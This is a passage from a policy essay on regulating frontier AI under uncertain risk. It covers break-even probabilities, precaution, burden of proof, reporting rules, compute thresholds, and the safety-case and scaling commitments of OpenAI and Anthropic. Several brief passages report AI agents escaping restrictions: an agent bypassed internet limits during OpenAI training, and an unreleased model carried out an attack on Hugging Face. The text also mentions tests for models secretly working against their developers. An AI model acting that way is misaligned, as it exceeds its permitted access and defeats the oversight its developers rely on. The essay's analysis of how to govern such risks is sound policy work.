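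A historian estimating the success rate of early rules would need a list of the hazards people suspected at the time, including the forgotten ones. Suppose only ten of 100 suspected hazards were real. Early rules might still have been worthwhile if those ten were disastrous and the rules imposed little burden. But a legislator who had heard only about the ten would greatly overestimate the chance that the next warning was correct.

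Even a careful study can have this problem. Morone and Woodhouse asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States, and they concluded that sensible precautions were part of the reason. They acknowledged that the country might have been lucky, or that some harm might not have appeared yet. Their question also covered only the United States, so it left out the 1984 leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people.

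## How can a government decide when probabilities are uncertain?

A legislator who can't get a reliable probability of a harm can instead ask how likely the harm would have to be for a rule's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks. That question is often easier to answer, and sometimes the answer is enough for her to decide.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a harm would cost D dollars and has a probability p of happening in any one year, so the expected yearly loss is pD. A rule that cuts the chance of the harm by a fraction r saves r × pD a year on average. If the rule costs C a year, it pays when rpD is greater than C. Dividing both sides by rD gives:

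p > C/(rD)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The legislator doesn't need to know p exactly, only whether it is above or below that figure.

Take an invented cyberattack that would do $100 billion of damage. Experts put its yearly chance anywhere from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Congress is considering three rules, each of which would cut the chance by a tenth (from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent, for example). They differ only in cost. Since rD is $10 billion, the results are:

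| Yearly cost of the rule | Break-even probability | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.05% | Yes, at every estimate in the range |
| $200 million | 2% | Only if the true figure is in the upper part of the range |
| $5 billion | 50% | No, at any estimate in the range |

The highest estimate is 50 times the lowest, but the disagreement affects the decision only on the $200 million rule. An expert who says 0.1 per cent and one who says 5 per cent should both support the cheapest rule and oppose the most expensive. The $200 million rule is therefore the only one for which a senator has a good reason to want a better estimate before voting.

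A legislator who refuses to name a probability still implies one by how she votes. A reader argued on AI Snake Oil, where Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published their essay against extinction forecasts, that any choice about which risks to prioritise reflects a judgement of how likely they are. A legislator who accepts the other figures and votes against the $200 million rule is acting as if the chance were below 2 per cent, even if she says that nobody can know.

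### What better evidence is worth

The same arithmetic shows how much a government should pay for a better estimate. Suppose the true yearly chance of the attack is equally likely to be 0.1 or 5 per cent. The average is 2.55 per cent, so the $200 million rule would save $255 million a year on average. The legislator should adopt it if she can learn nothing more, for an expected net gain of $55 million a year.

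Suppose she could learn the true figure from a study before she votes. If it is 5 per cent, the rule saves $500 million and she adopts it, for a gain of $300 million. If it is 0.1 per cent, the rule saves only $10 million, so she rejects it and gains nothing. The average of $300 million and zero is $150 million, which is $95 million more than she could expect without the study. Economists call this difference the value of information. It is zero for the other two rules, because neither result would change her vote.

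Real studies make mistakes. A study that gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time would be worth about $46 million a year. A study that was right only 60 per cent of the time would be worth nothing, because she would adopt the rule whatever the result. Even after a reassuring result, the average chance would be 2.06 per cent, still just above the break-even point.

This is one reason two forecasts with the same probability can call for different policies, a point Narayanan and Kapoor take from a paper by Friedman and Zeckhauser. If the 2.55 per cent came from a century of records, another study would probably change little, but if it is an average of two very different possibilities, finding out which is true would be very useful.

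Even when a study is worth doing, the government may not need to wait for its results. In this example, each year without the rule costs $55 million on average, so the government should adopt the rule, start the study, and repeal the rule if the study shows it isn't needed. Waiting makes more sense if companies would have to spend heavily on equipment they couldn't resell, or if the rule would be hard to repeal.

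A rule may also justify its cost by producing evidence. Suppose a reporting duty costs $5 million a year and cuts the risk by only 0.1 per cent. The risk reduction alone would cover that cost only if the probability were at least 5 per cent, the top of the range. But if the reports revealed the true probability, they would be worth up to $95 million a year to a legislator deciding on the $200 million rule. She would learn less from actual reports, because a developer may know what its model can do but not how many criminals will use it.

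### Other figures that are uncertain

The example assumes that everyone knows how well the rules work, but nobody has measured this for most AI rules. If the $200 million rule might cut the risk by anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent, its break-even probability could be anywhere from 10 per cent down to 1 per cent. If the $5 million rule cut the risk by only 2 per cent, it would break even at 0.25 per cent and would no longer be worth its cost at the lowest probability estimates. The $5 billion rule would still not be worth its cost, since even a 20 per cent cut would leave its break-even point at 25 per cent.

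The rule's value also depends on how well it works when the danger is greatest. Suppose the $200 million rule cuts the risk by 15 per cent if the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, but by only 5 per cent if the chance is 5 per cent, perhaps because more capable models are better at evading it. Its average effect is still 10 per cent, but the expected saving falls from $255 million to about $133 million, which is less than the rule costs.

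The cost of the rule may be just as uncertain. Break-even analysis requires an estimate of that cost, and in the dispute over SB 1047, neither side estimated what the bill would cost in lost innovation. The result also depends on the size of the harm. Anthropic's draft bill covers damage of more than $1 billion. If each attack caused exactly $1 billion in damage, the $200 million rule would break even only if there were two attacks every year.

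Some harms have no agreed dollar value, but for some of these a legislature can count deaths instead. If an attack would kill 10,000 people and has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, a rule that cuts that chance by a tenth would save an average of 20 lives a year. If the rule costs $200 million a year, that is $10 million per life saved, which officials can compare with what they spend to prevent deaths on the roads. There is no similar comparison for human extinction or the loss of political freedom.

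A further problem is that some people consider extinction infinitely bad because it would also prevent all future lives. If D is infinite, the break-even probability is zero, and any rule that reduces the risk at all is justified, however burdensome it is. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists justifies belief because the reward would be infinite. They add that a 1 per cent risk of a finite catastrophe, with billions of lives at stake, would also seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development.

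The formula becomes less useful for the largest harms. If the damage were $100 trillion, even the $5 billion rule would pay for itself at a probability of 0.05 per cent, and nobody can say whether the real probability is above or below that. Still, a small probability isn't always a reason to do nothing. As another reader of AI Snake Oil pointed out, nobody would want a critical part of a nuclear power plant to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking. Engineers can test such a part and estimate its failure rate, but there is no comparable way to get that information for extinction.

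### Preparing for the worst case

When probabilities are this poor, some philosophers would use a decision rule that doesn't need them. The Rio Declaration only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. A decision rule goes further because, as Carter and Peterson explain, it states when it would be irrational not to act. They note that philosophers have no standard version of such a rule.

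The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed one in 2006, which he called the Core Precautionary Principle. He started from maximin, the rule that one should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A person who always followed maximin would never cross a road. Gardiner therefore limited it to cases that meet four conditions, three of them from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to distrust the ones they have.
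- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes they could hardly accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

A rule that developers must test hacking agents on computers with no internet connection comes close to meeting these conditions. Nobody can give the probability that an escaped agent will cause a disaster, but the break-in at Hugging Face shows that the danger is realistic. Developers would lose some convenience but could still do most of the research. A ban on all new frontier models is much harder to justify this way, because it would mean giving up possible medical treatments and better defences against cyberattacks, which many people care a great deal about.

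Gardiner's principle works poorly for measures that offer only partial protection. Read strictly, maximin would reject even the $5 million rule in the earlier example, because the worst outcome without the rule is a $100 billion attack, and the worst outcome with it is the same attack plus a $5 million bill. The principle suits measures that make a disaster impossible, or nearly so, but most AI rules would only make one less likely.

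*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) suggests a way round this by giving the worst outcomes extra weight, but not exclusive weight. For example, a legislature could count each dollar of catastrophic loss as two dollars, which would lower the middle rule's break-even probability from 2 to 1 per cent. The paper bases precaution on an aversion to risk itself, not on a dislike of unknown odds, so a government could stay cautious about a catastrophe even after researchers had produced a good estimate of its probability. People similarly insure their houses even though insurers know the odds of a fire quite well.

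*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the main cases. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation and finds no way to rank them from weak to strong. A captain in fog, for instance, may slow down, post a lookout or stay further from the shore, and none of these is a stronger version of another. This is a fair criticism of Gardiner's attempt to find one principle behind all such practices, but it matters less to a legislator deciding whether a particular precaution is worth taking.

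### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a more basic objection to the strong form of precaution, which he describes as requiring regulation even if nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. He rejects it because it leads "in no direction at all". Regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so the principle forbids both.

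The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* gives the example of arsenic in American drinking water. Scientists disagreed about how dangerous low levels were, but in the worst case more than 100 people might die each year. Precaution seems to require a stricter limit. But the limit would make water more expensive, and some households might then switch to private wells with even more arsenic, a risk that a strong precautionary principle would also forbid.

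AI rules involve similar trade-offs. If a government kept a model that finds software flaws off the market, it would deny the model to criminals, but also to hospitals trying to repair their systems.

This argument is convincing against a principle that treats every possible harm as a reason for a ban. It is weaker against Gardiner's principle, which applies only if the cautious option avoids an unacceptable outcome without creating another. It also doesn't show that the risks on each side are equal. For example, installing a smoke alarm carries a tiny risk of falling off the ladder, but that doesn't leave people unable to decide.

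Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, prefers to balance costs against benefits. That is sensible when the figures exist, but they often don't, which is why people turn to precaution. Break-even analysis helps in some of these cases because it can show whether to adopt the cheapest and most expensive proposals without a precise probability.

America has used both precaution and cost-benefit analysis, and its ruling on leaded petrol is an example of precaution. People often treat the two methods as rival traditions, however. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* gives the standard account, in which Europe follows precaution and America follows cost-benefit analysis.

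### Could restrictions increase the risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Sunstein by claiming that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. This could happen if one country held back its developers and a less careful country built the most capable systems first. Limits on open models might also leave defenders with worse tools than attackers, who would ignore the law.

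In the formula, r would then be negative, because the rule would raise the chance of harm. Suppose the $200 million rule has a 70 per cent chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 30 per cent chance of raising it by a tenth. On average it cuts the risk by only 4 per cent, so its break-even probability rises from 2 to 5 per cent. The rule looked reasonable before, but now its expected benefit barely exceeds its cost even if the worried experts are right.

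One reader of the essay objected that the uncertainty applies to both sides, so this claim is no more certain than the extinction forecasts. Another commenter on AI Snake Oil replied that the costs of restricting AI may be enormous and that the essay seemed not to count them. Both are right, but neither point is enough to decide what a government should do. If a rule were equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same amount, it wouldn't be worth adopting, so its supporters need some reason to think it will help.

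Governments have a good reason to require that AI agents be isolated during tests, because agents have already escaped and attacked a real company. The reason for limiting computing power in a single country is weaker, because the effect depends on how other countries respond.

One reader used the example of aliens to argue that a lack of data is no excuse for ignoring a danger. Suppose people received reliable but vague news that aliens would arrive in 20 years. There would be no past cases and hardly any theory to rely on, yet nobody would think it wise to ignore the news. The example supports this point, but it assumes that the aliens are certainly coming, whereas people disagree about whether anyone will build an AI system powerful enough to take control.

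### Decisions that are hard to undo

A reversible choice needs less evidence than an irreversible one. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. Releasing it is worth $1 billion to the public if it is safe, but causes a net loss of $10 billion if it is dangerous, because nobody can recall the copies. The expected value of releasing it now is 0.95 × $1 billion minus 0.05 × $10 billion, or $450 million.

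That is positive, so a simple cost-benefit test would allow the release. But suppose a year of tests would show for certain whether the model was dangerous, at the cost of $100 million in delayed benefits if it turned out to be safe. Waiting would be worth 0.95 × $900 million, or $855 million. The government should wait, even though releasing now is better than never releasing the model.

If the developer kept the model on its own servers, it could withdraw the model as soon as problems appeared. Suppose this limits the loss to $1 billion. Immediate release is now worth $900 million, slightly more than waiting. Release has become the better choice only because the developer can correct a mistake, since the model is just as likely to be dangerous as before.

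David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that people can easily change a technology early in its development but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and daily life depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. This problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, adds to the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, because a government that waits for evidence may become less able to act on it.

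For example, regulators could ask the makers of hospital scheduling agents to include a reliable off switch before the first sale. If they waited until thousands of hospitals had built their rotas around agents without an off switch, adding one could disrupt care across the country.

Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer options that would let them discover mistakes quickly and correct them easily, rather than stop new technologies until they understood them. The contrast between the rigid Delaney clause and the adjustable gene-splicing guidelines suggests that this advice applies to laws as well.

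The dilemma isn't equally severe for every technology. Americans kept driving after the government began to phase out leaded petrol, which they had used for about fifty years. A developer can change a model on its own servers overnight, which is much easier than rebuilding a dam. Models with published weights are the clearest exception, and agents that firms have reorganised their work around may be another.

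### Who should have to prove what?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer may release a model if the government must prove that it is dangerous, but not if the developer must prove that it is safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. They think this matters most when a restriction is costly and the costs fall unevenly, as when a government asks companies that benefit from open models to give them up because of a speculative danger. The precautionary principle reverses that burden, and Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, sums it up as the advice to be cautious until someone has established that a step is safe.

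A government could instead let the burden depend on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that blocking a safe model would cost B in lost benefits, that releasing a dangerous one would cost L, and that q is the chance that the model is dangerous. The expected cost of blocking it is (1 − q)B, and the expected cost of releasing it is qL. Blocking is better when:

q > B/(B + L)

If a wrong release would do ten times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the developer should have to show that the chance of danger is below about 9 per cent. If it would do a thousand times as much harm, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. For an ordinary chatbot, a wrong refusal might do more harm than a wrong release, and it would be reasonable to make the government prove its case.

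But neither developers nor regulators can yet measure the chance of losing control of a very capable system. A burden of proof that nobody can meet amounts to a ban, so arguments about who should bear it are arguments about whether to allow the system at all.

A fairer division of the burden of proof would reflect the fact that developers already hold much of the evidence. A law could require them to hand it over and still leave the government to show that the evidence justifies a restriction. This would respect much of what Narayanan and Kapoor want, since a model's critics would no longer lose simply because the developer had kept its tests secret.

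*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes a heavier duty on developers, who should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. That leaves open Khlaaf and Myers West's question of who decides what is unacceptable.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should bear part of this burden before a model is finished. During training at OpenAI, an agent had recently bypassed internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot, and the company had paused work on its most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the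 scores it receives.

Ideally the documents would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", because new complexities emerge as models become more capable, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It therefore proposed a duty to make an organised argument, but did not claim that developers already know how to make a conclusive one.

According to 卜's article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documents supporting a training run would cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another employee would write a dissent identifying weaknesses in the argument, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Auditors would have enough access to check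 the claims. If staff discovered a problem that undermined the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would activate a plan to pause all affected training.

Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. This is sensible, but it would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because staff saw the June alarm and decided to carry on. The veto and the dissent might help more with such errors of judgement, provided the people involved are willing to delay a valuable model.

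The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning, but not the use of a model inside the company or by the public. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the list in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted board members and technical staff to have vetoes, so that the decision wouldn't rest with one level of management.

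OpenAI has since extended its requirements. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also reports that these requirements slowed OpenAI's releases. The company has accepted that delay, but outsiders can't tell how weak a safety case would have to be for it to stop a profitable model.

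Outside assessors may provide some of that information. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. Apollo, for example, will send a team of six for four months to check whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will examine four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that the behaviour does not appear in demanding tests, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. An independent check of claims like these is much more useful than a general assurance that a model is safe.

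The assessors' independence has limits. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but said they fell short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

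On 30 November OpenAI suggested a similar duty for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards that would require companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. One advantage is that a careful company would no longer lose ground to a careless one. This is a good public reason for a common rule, and it also gives OpenAI a commercial reason to want its rivals to bear the same costs.

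The threshold would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A developer could therefore avoid the duty to prove safety if its model became more capable but its perplexity didn't improve enough to reach the threshold.

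The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. OpenAI's earlier plan for federal legislation had a similar gap. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, found that the plan specified how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how anyone would measure models, define thresholds or set up the bodies to assess them. Before a legislature could make developers prove that their systems are safe, it would have to decide who judges the proof and give them the means to check it.

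## Should the standard of evidence depend on the kind of rule?

A government might want strong evidence before banning a model, but very little before asking the developer to fill in a form. Casper and colleagues build much of their case on this difference. They define substantive rules as limits on what developers can do with their AI systems, and process rules as limits on how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule.

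They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. They argue the opposite for process rules, because the government has more reason to make developers document a risk that nobody understands well. A mistaken ban deprives people of a useful model, while an unnecessary report mostly wastes staff time. Reports may also help the government decide whether it needs a ban.

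Ignorance is a reason to adopt a process rule only if the rule makes somebody find something out or share what they know. A rule that developers must test hacking agents on computers with no internet connection counts as a process rule because it governs how they work, but it would produce hardly any evidence about how dangerous the agents are. Its supporters therefore need evidence of the danger itself, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

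### What the 15 measures would reveal

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that governments could adopt without first deciding which AI risks are real. Nine of them require developers to document something. For example:

- **Registration.** A developer would tell the government about each frontier system, even one it didn't plan to release. Officials would then know who has such systems. This matters because an unreleased model did most of the work in the Hugging Face attack.
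- **Shutdown procedures.** A developer would state whether it has a way to shut down the systems under its control, and what it is. It wouldn't have to create one, but a blank answer would tell officials a lot.
- **Outside risk assessments.** Independent assessors would report what access they had, what methods they used and what they found. Readers could compare this with the developer's own assessment.
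- **Monitoring after release.** Developers would report periodically on how people use their systems and with what effects, which could reveal kinds of misuse that nobody had tested for.

Developers would publish redacted versions of these documents and give regulators the full text. Courts could also compare a defendant's documents with those of similar companies. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, and the developer's records contained two pages on hacking tests while each of its main competitors had forty, a judge would have good reason to ask why. Casper and colleagues compared six countries and the European Union in February 2025 and found that none gave courts the power to make such comparisons.

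Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* as an example of how a company's internal discussion of a danger can help a plaintiff win. If every developer has to keep records of such discussions, a company can no longer protect itself by writing nothing down.

### How far the advocates of evidence agree

The best-known advocates of a high standard of evidence have come to support much of this. By July 2025, all seventeen people who signed the 2024 call for science- and evidence-based policy were urging governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers. Five of them had also helped lead, write or advise on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested the same month he vetoed SB 1047.

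In that report, Bommasani and colleagues take no position on any particular bill. They recommend "trust but verify", in which developers disclose what they know and outsiders check it. In an earlier index, major developers had averaged 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects after release.

Bommasani and colleagues also want developers to disclose how much time and access outside testers had, whether the developer paid them, and whether they were free to publish their findings. Without this information, the public can't judge how rigorous the tests were, or even whether testers investigated independently for a month or spent an afternoon under the developer's supervision.

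Many researchers currently risk legal trouble if they test a model without the developer's permission. To find out whether criminals could get dangerous help from a model, a researcher may have to bypass its safeguards, which often breaks the company's terms of service. She could lose her account or be sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a "safe harbor", a legal protection for people who do this testing in good faith. Bommasani and colleagues support the proposal and compare it to the protection computer security researchers already have.

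They suggest requiring developers to report accidents and misuse, and allowing users to do so. One of their models is the confidential US aviation reporting system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. They would begin with a short list of harms and expand it as officials learn more, because broad definitions in other fields have sometimes buried important reports under trivial ones.

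They also suggest that a developer could be excused from some of these reporting duties if it tested a model enough before release and published a summary. This seems a poor trade, because the government would give up the reports that could show what the tests had missed.

### Three hard cases

A mandatory audit could be any of three different rules. The first requires an auditor to check only that a developer ran the tests it had promised to run, so nobody has to agree on how safe a model must be. The second requires the auditor to certify that the model is acceptably safe, so somebody must first decide what is acceptable. The third also bars the developer from releasing the model without that certificate, which makes the audit a licence. A legislator could support the first rule on little evidence and still demand much more before voting for the third.

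Even a registration rule could keep a small company out of the market if complying cost too much. Casper and colleagues say that the worst outcome of a badly drawn registration rule is some unintended paperwork, which they consider practically negligible next to the risks from AI. That is fair for a company that has spent $100 million on training a model, but a start-up with a budget of $1 million a year might well drop its project if the paperwork cost $300,000. The rule would then have much the same effect as a ban. A government could avoid this with a shorter form or an exemption. US workplaces with ten or fewer employees, for example, don't have to keep certain injury records.

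The hardest case is a reporting rule that stops a release if the developer breaks it. Suppose a law bars a company from releasing a model until it files a report of its test results. If officials can check only that the report is complete, the company can end the delay by adding what is missing. But if they can reject a complete report because the results worry them, they are deciding whether the model is safe enough, and they need evidence and a standard for that decision. A vague requirement for an "adequate" report could give officials this power without any debate in the legislature.

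A legislator should therefore ask what a developer must do to comply, what happens to one that can't, and how easily the government could undo a mistake, instead of relying on the rule's label.

### Objections to rules that gather evidence

**They cost too much.** Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take even the most burdensome steps, such as risk assessments and staged releases. Bommasani and colleagues add that companies already produce much of the information for their own use. These are good answers for the largest developers. Even if companies are already doing the work, a law would make their reports easier to compare and stop them from abandoning the work when it became inconvenient.

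The government also has to pay people to read the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will need billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review mandatory reports of cyber incidents, though they think the benefits are probably much greater. An AI scheme limited to a few frontier developers should cost far less, but a reporting law with no money for staff would leave the reports unread.

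**The regulator will find other things to do.** Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the US Office of Science and Technology Policy, made this argument while SB 1047 was before the legislature. The version of the bill he discussed would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive safety certificates from developers. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, he imagines that the feared catastrophes don't happen and the division's staff have little to do. Parents begin to use AI to teach their children at home, and the teachers' unions press politicians to respond. The division regulates the models those parents use, so it re-examines their safety certificates, demands company records and perhaps helps to bring a lawsuit. Grateful legislators then give it more staff and wider powers.

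This story is hypothetical, but its incentives are realistic. That version of the bill also let the division decide how much computing power brought an adapted model under its control, so it could have expanded its own authority. A legislature can reduce the danger by defining the agency's job narrowly and making such decisions itself.

One of Ball's readers replied that having no agency might be worse, because if a scandal occurs, politicians will write a law during the panic, and it may be broader and less careful. This is also a prediction, but Ball did come to support some modest rules. In 2025 he and Ketan Ramakrishnan wrote that meaningful transparency requirements of some kind "seem prudent and warranted".

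**Developers will report paperwork instead of risk.** A company could file a long report on its safety committees without saying whether its model can hack into a bank's computers. Critics call this "transparency washing", and it is probably the most serious of these objections. Mandatory reporting can fail too. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that people often don't report bad reactions to vaccines even when the rules require it. Their remedies include public disclosure, outside checks and a plan for how officials will use the information they receive. Whistleblower protection would also help, particularly if it covered employees who report that their company broke its own safety policy. Releasing a model without the promised tests may be dangerous but legal, so a law that protects only reports of crimes wouldn't protect an employee who reported it.

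**Information rules can lead to restrictions**, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. They answer that reports would do so only by persuading policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. But policymakers don't always read evidence calmly, and one alarming incident report could lead to a hasty ban. Reports can also lead governments to relax their rules, as laboratory results did for gene splicing, so a developer that believes its models are safe has something to gain from a record that shows it.

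### Whom should the rules cover?

Most AI laws and bills use a threshold to spare small developers. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses a "systemic risk". Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research had found models above 10²⁶ especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Legislators chose the figure to roughly capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

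The threshold soon began to look out of date, because the computing power used to train a model had become a weaker guide to what it could do. Shortly after Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power after the user asked a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

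What counts as training is also unclear. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing power it used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that crashed. If two states answered differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other. Suppose a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate its data. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model is over SB 1047's limit only if the operations used to generate data count.

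Casper and colleagues accept that computing power and cost can be poor proxies for risk, but defend thresholds based on them as a stopgap until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves. Their defence is strongest for process rules, since the developer of a wrongly included model only has to do some extra paperwork. Bommasani and colleagues similarly would use computing power, if at all, as a simple first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's effects on society until people are using it.

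A threshold could instead be based on dangerous abilities, but if a developer has new duties only once it discovers that its model can help make a weapon, it has a reason not to look. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose regulating companies instead of models. In their example, the law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the amount is only illustrative.

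This approach would cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a spy on the staff or theft of a valuable training method. It would also avoid arguments over when an updated model counts as new, because the company would report at regular intervals on all its systems. Banks already face rules of this kind, because a bank's conduct can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

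A company might try to escape the threshold by dividing $1.2 billion of research among three subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have dealt with such tricks before and could count companies under common control as one. A small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply is a harder problem. Bommasani and colleagues caution against thresholds based on a developer's general size for this reason, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer with great influence. They also worry that such thresholds would cover huge companies that are only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending would mostly avoid covering those companies, but it would still miss small developers that build dangerous models cheaply.

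Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer for what to do if dangerous abilities spread widely. Company-based rules are a sensible way to gather evidence about the frontier, where new dangers are likely to appear first, but they would do much less to control an ability that hundreds of small developers already had.

### Agreeing before the evidence arrives

One way to agree in advance is an if-then rule, which in its basic form requires certain protections if a model has a certain capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, calls such agreements if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents them as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing new technology unnecessarily. Karnofsky (2024) adds that developers would delay deployment if necessary. Transformer noted that this closely resembles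 the blueprint that Bommasani and his co-signatories proposed in 2024.

An if-then rule needs a condition that people can test and a default for inconclusive results. In the case of the trial with 153 novices, the default would probably have determined whether safeguards applied. Suppose a law had required stronger safeguards if a trial showed that a model at least doubled novices' odds of completing the main laboratory tasks. That trial was too small to detect a doubling reliably, so a real danger could easily have gone without safeguards. If the law had instead required the safeguards unless a trial ruled out a doubling, they would probably have applied, because the results didn't rule one out.

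People may also disagree afterwards about whether the condition was met. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical promise, made in 2020, to pause AI development if a model seemed to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have since done such things, or nearly done them, and that companies should therefore pause. But these conditions were chosen after the events, and someone in 2020 might have chosen different ones or asked for evidence of actual harm. The example supports writing precise conditions early more than it supports pausing now.

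Legislators can also agree on when to reconsider a rule. A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A scheduled review makes officials reconsider the rule on a fixed date, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing. In a divided legislature, doing nothing is often the most likely outcome, so the choice between a sunset clause and a review can decide whether the rule survives.

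A sunset clause makes most sense for a burdensome restriction supported by limited evidence. If Congress banned the release of a certain type of model for three years, supporters would have to show at the end that the ban was still worth keeping. It is usually better to review a reporting duty than to let it expire, because annual reports become more useful as they accumulate. Officials might need to ask about different incidents or use a better measure than computing power. California has amended its data breach law several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared.

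### Did Anthropic's commitments hold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company adopted voluntarily in September 2023, is the best-known attempt to put if-then commitments into practice. It set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it also included a commitment to pause. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version without that commitment. Firstpost reports that the company blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

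Some of the commitments had worked. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 it activated the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original announcement. This is Anthropic's own account, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which criticizes the new version, also credits Anthropic for the safeguards and for influencing other developers.

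The conditions were much harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, developers have more powerful models. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but it found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

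The more demanding commitments also depended on other developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some further commitments apply only if Anthropic is confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions.

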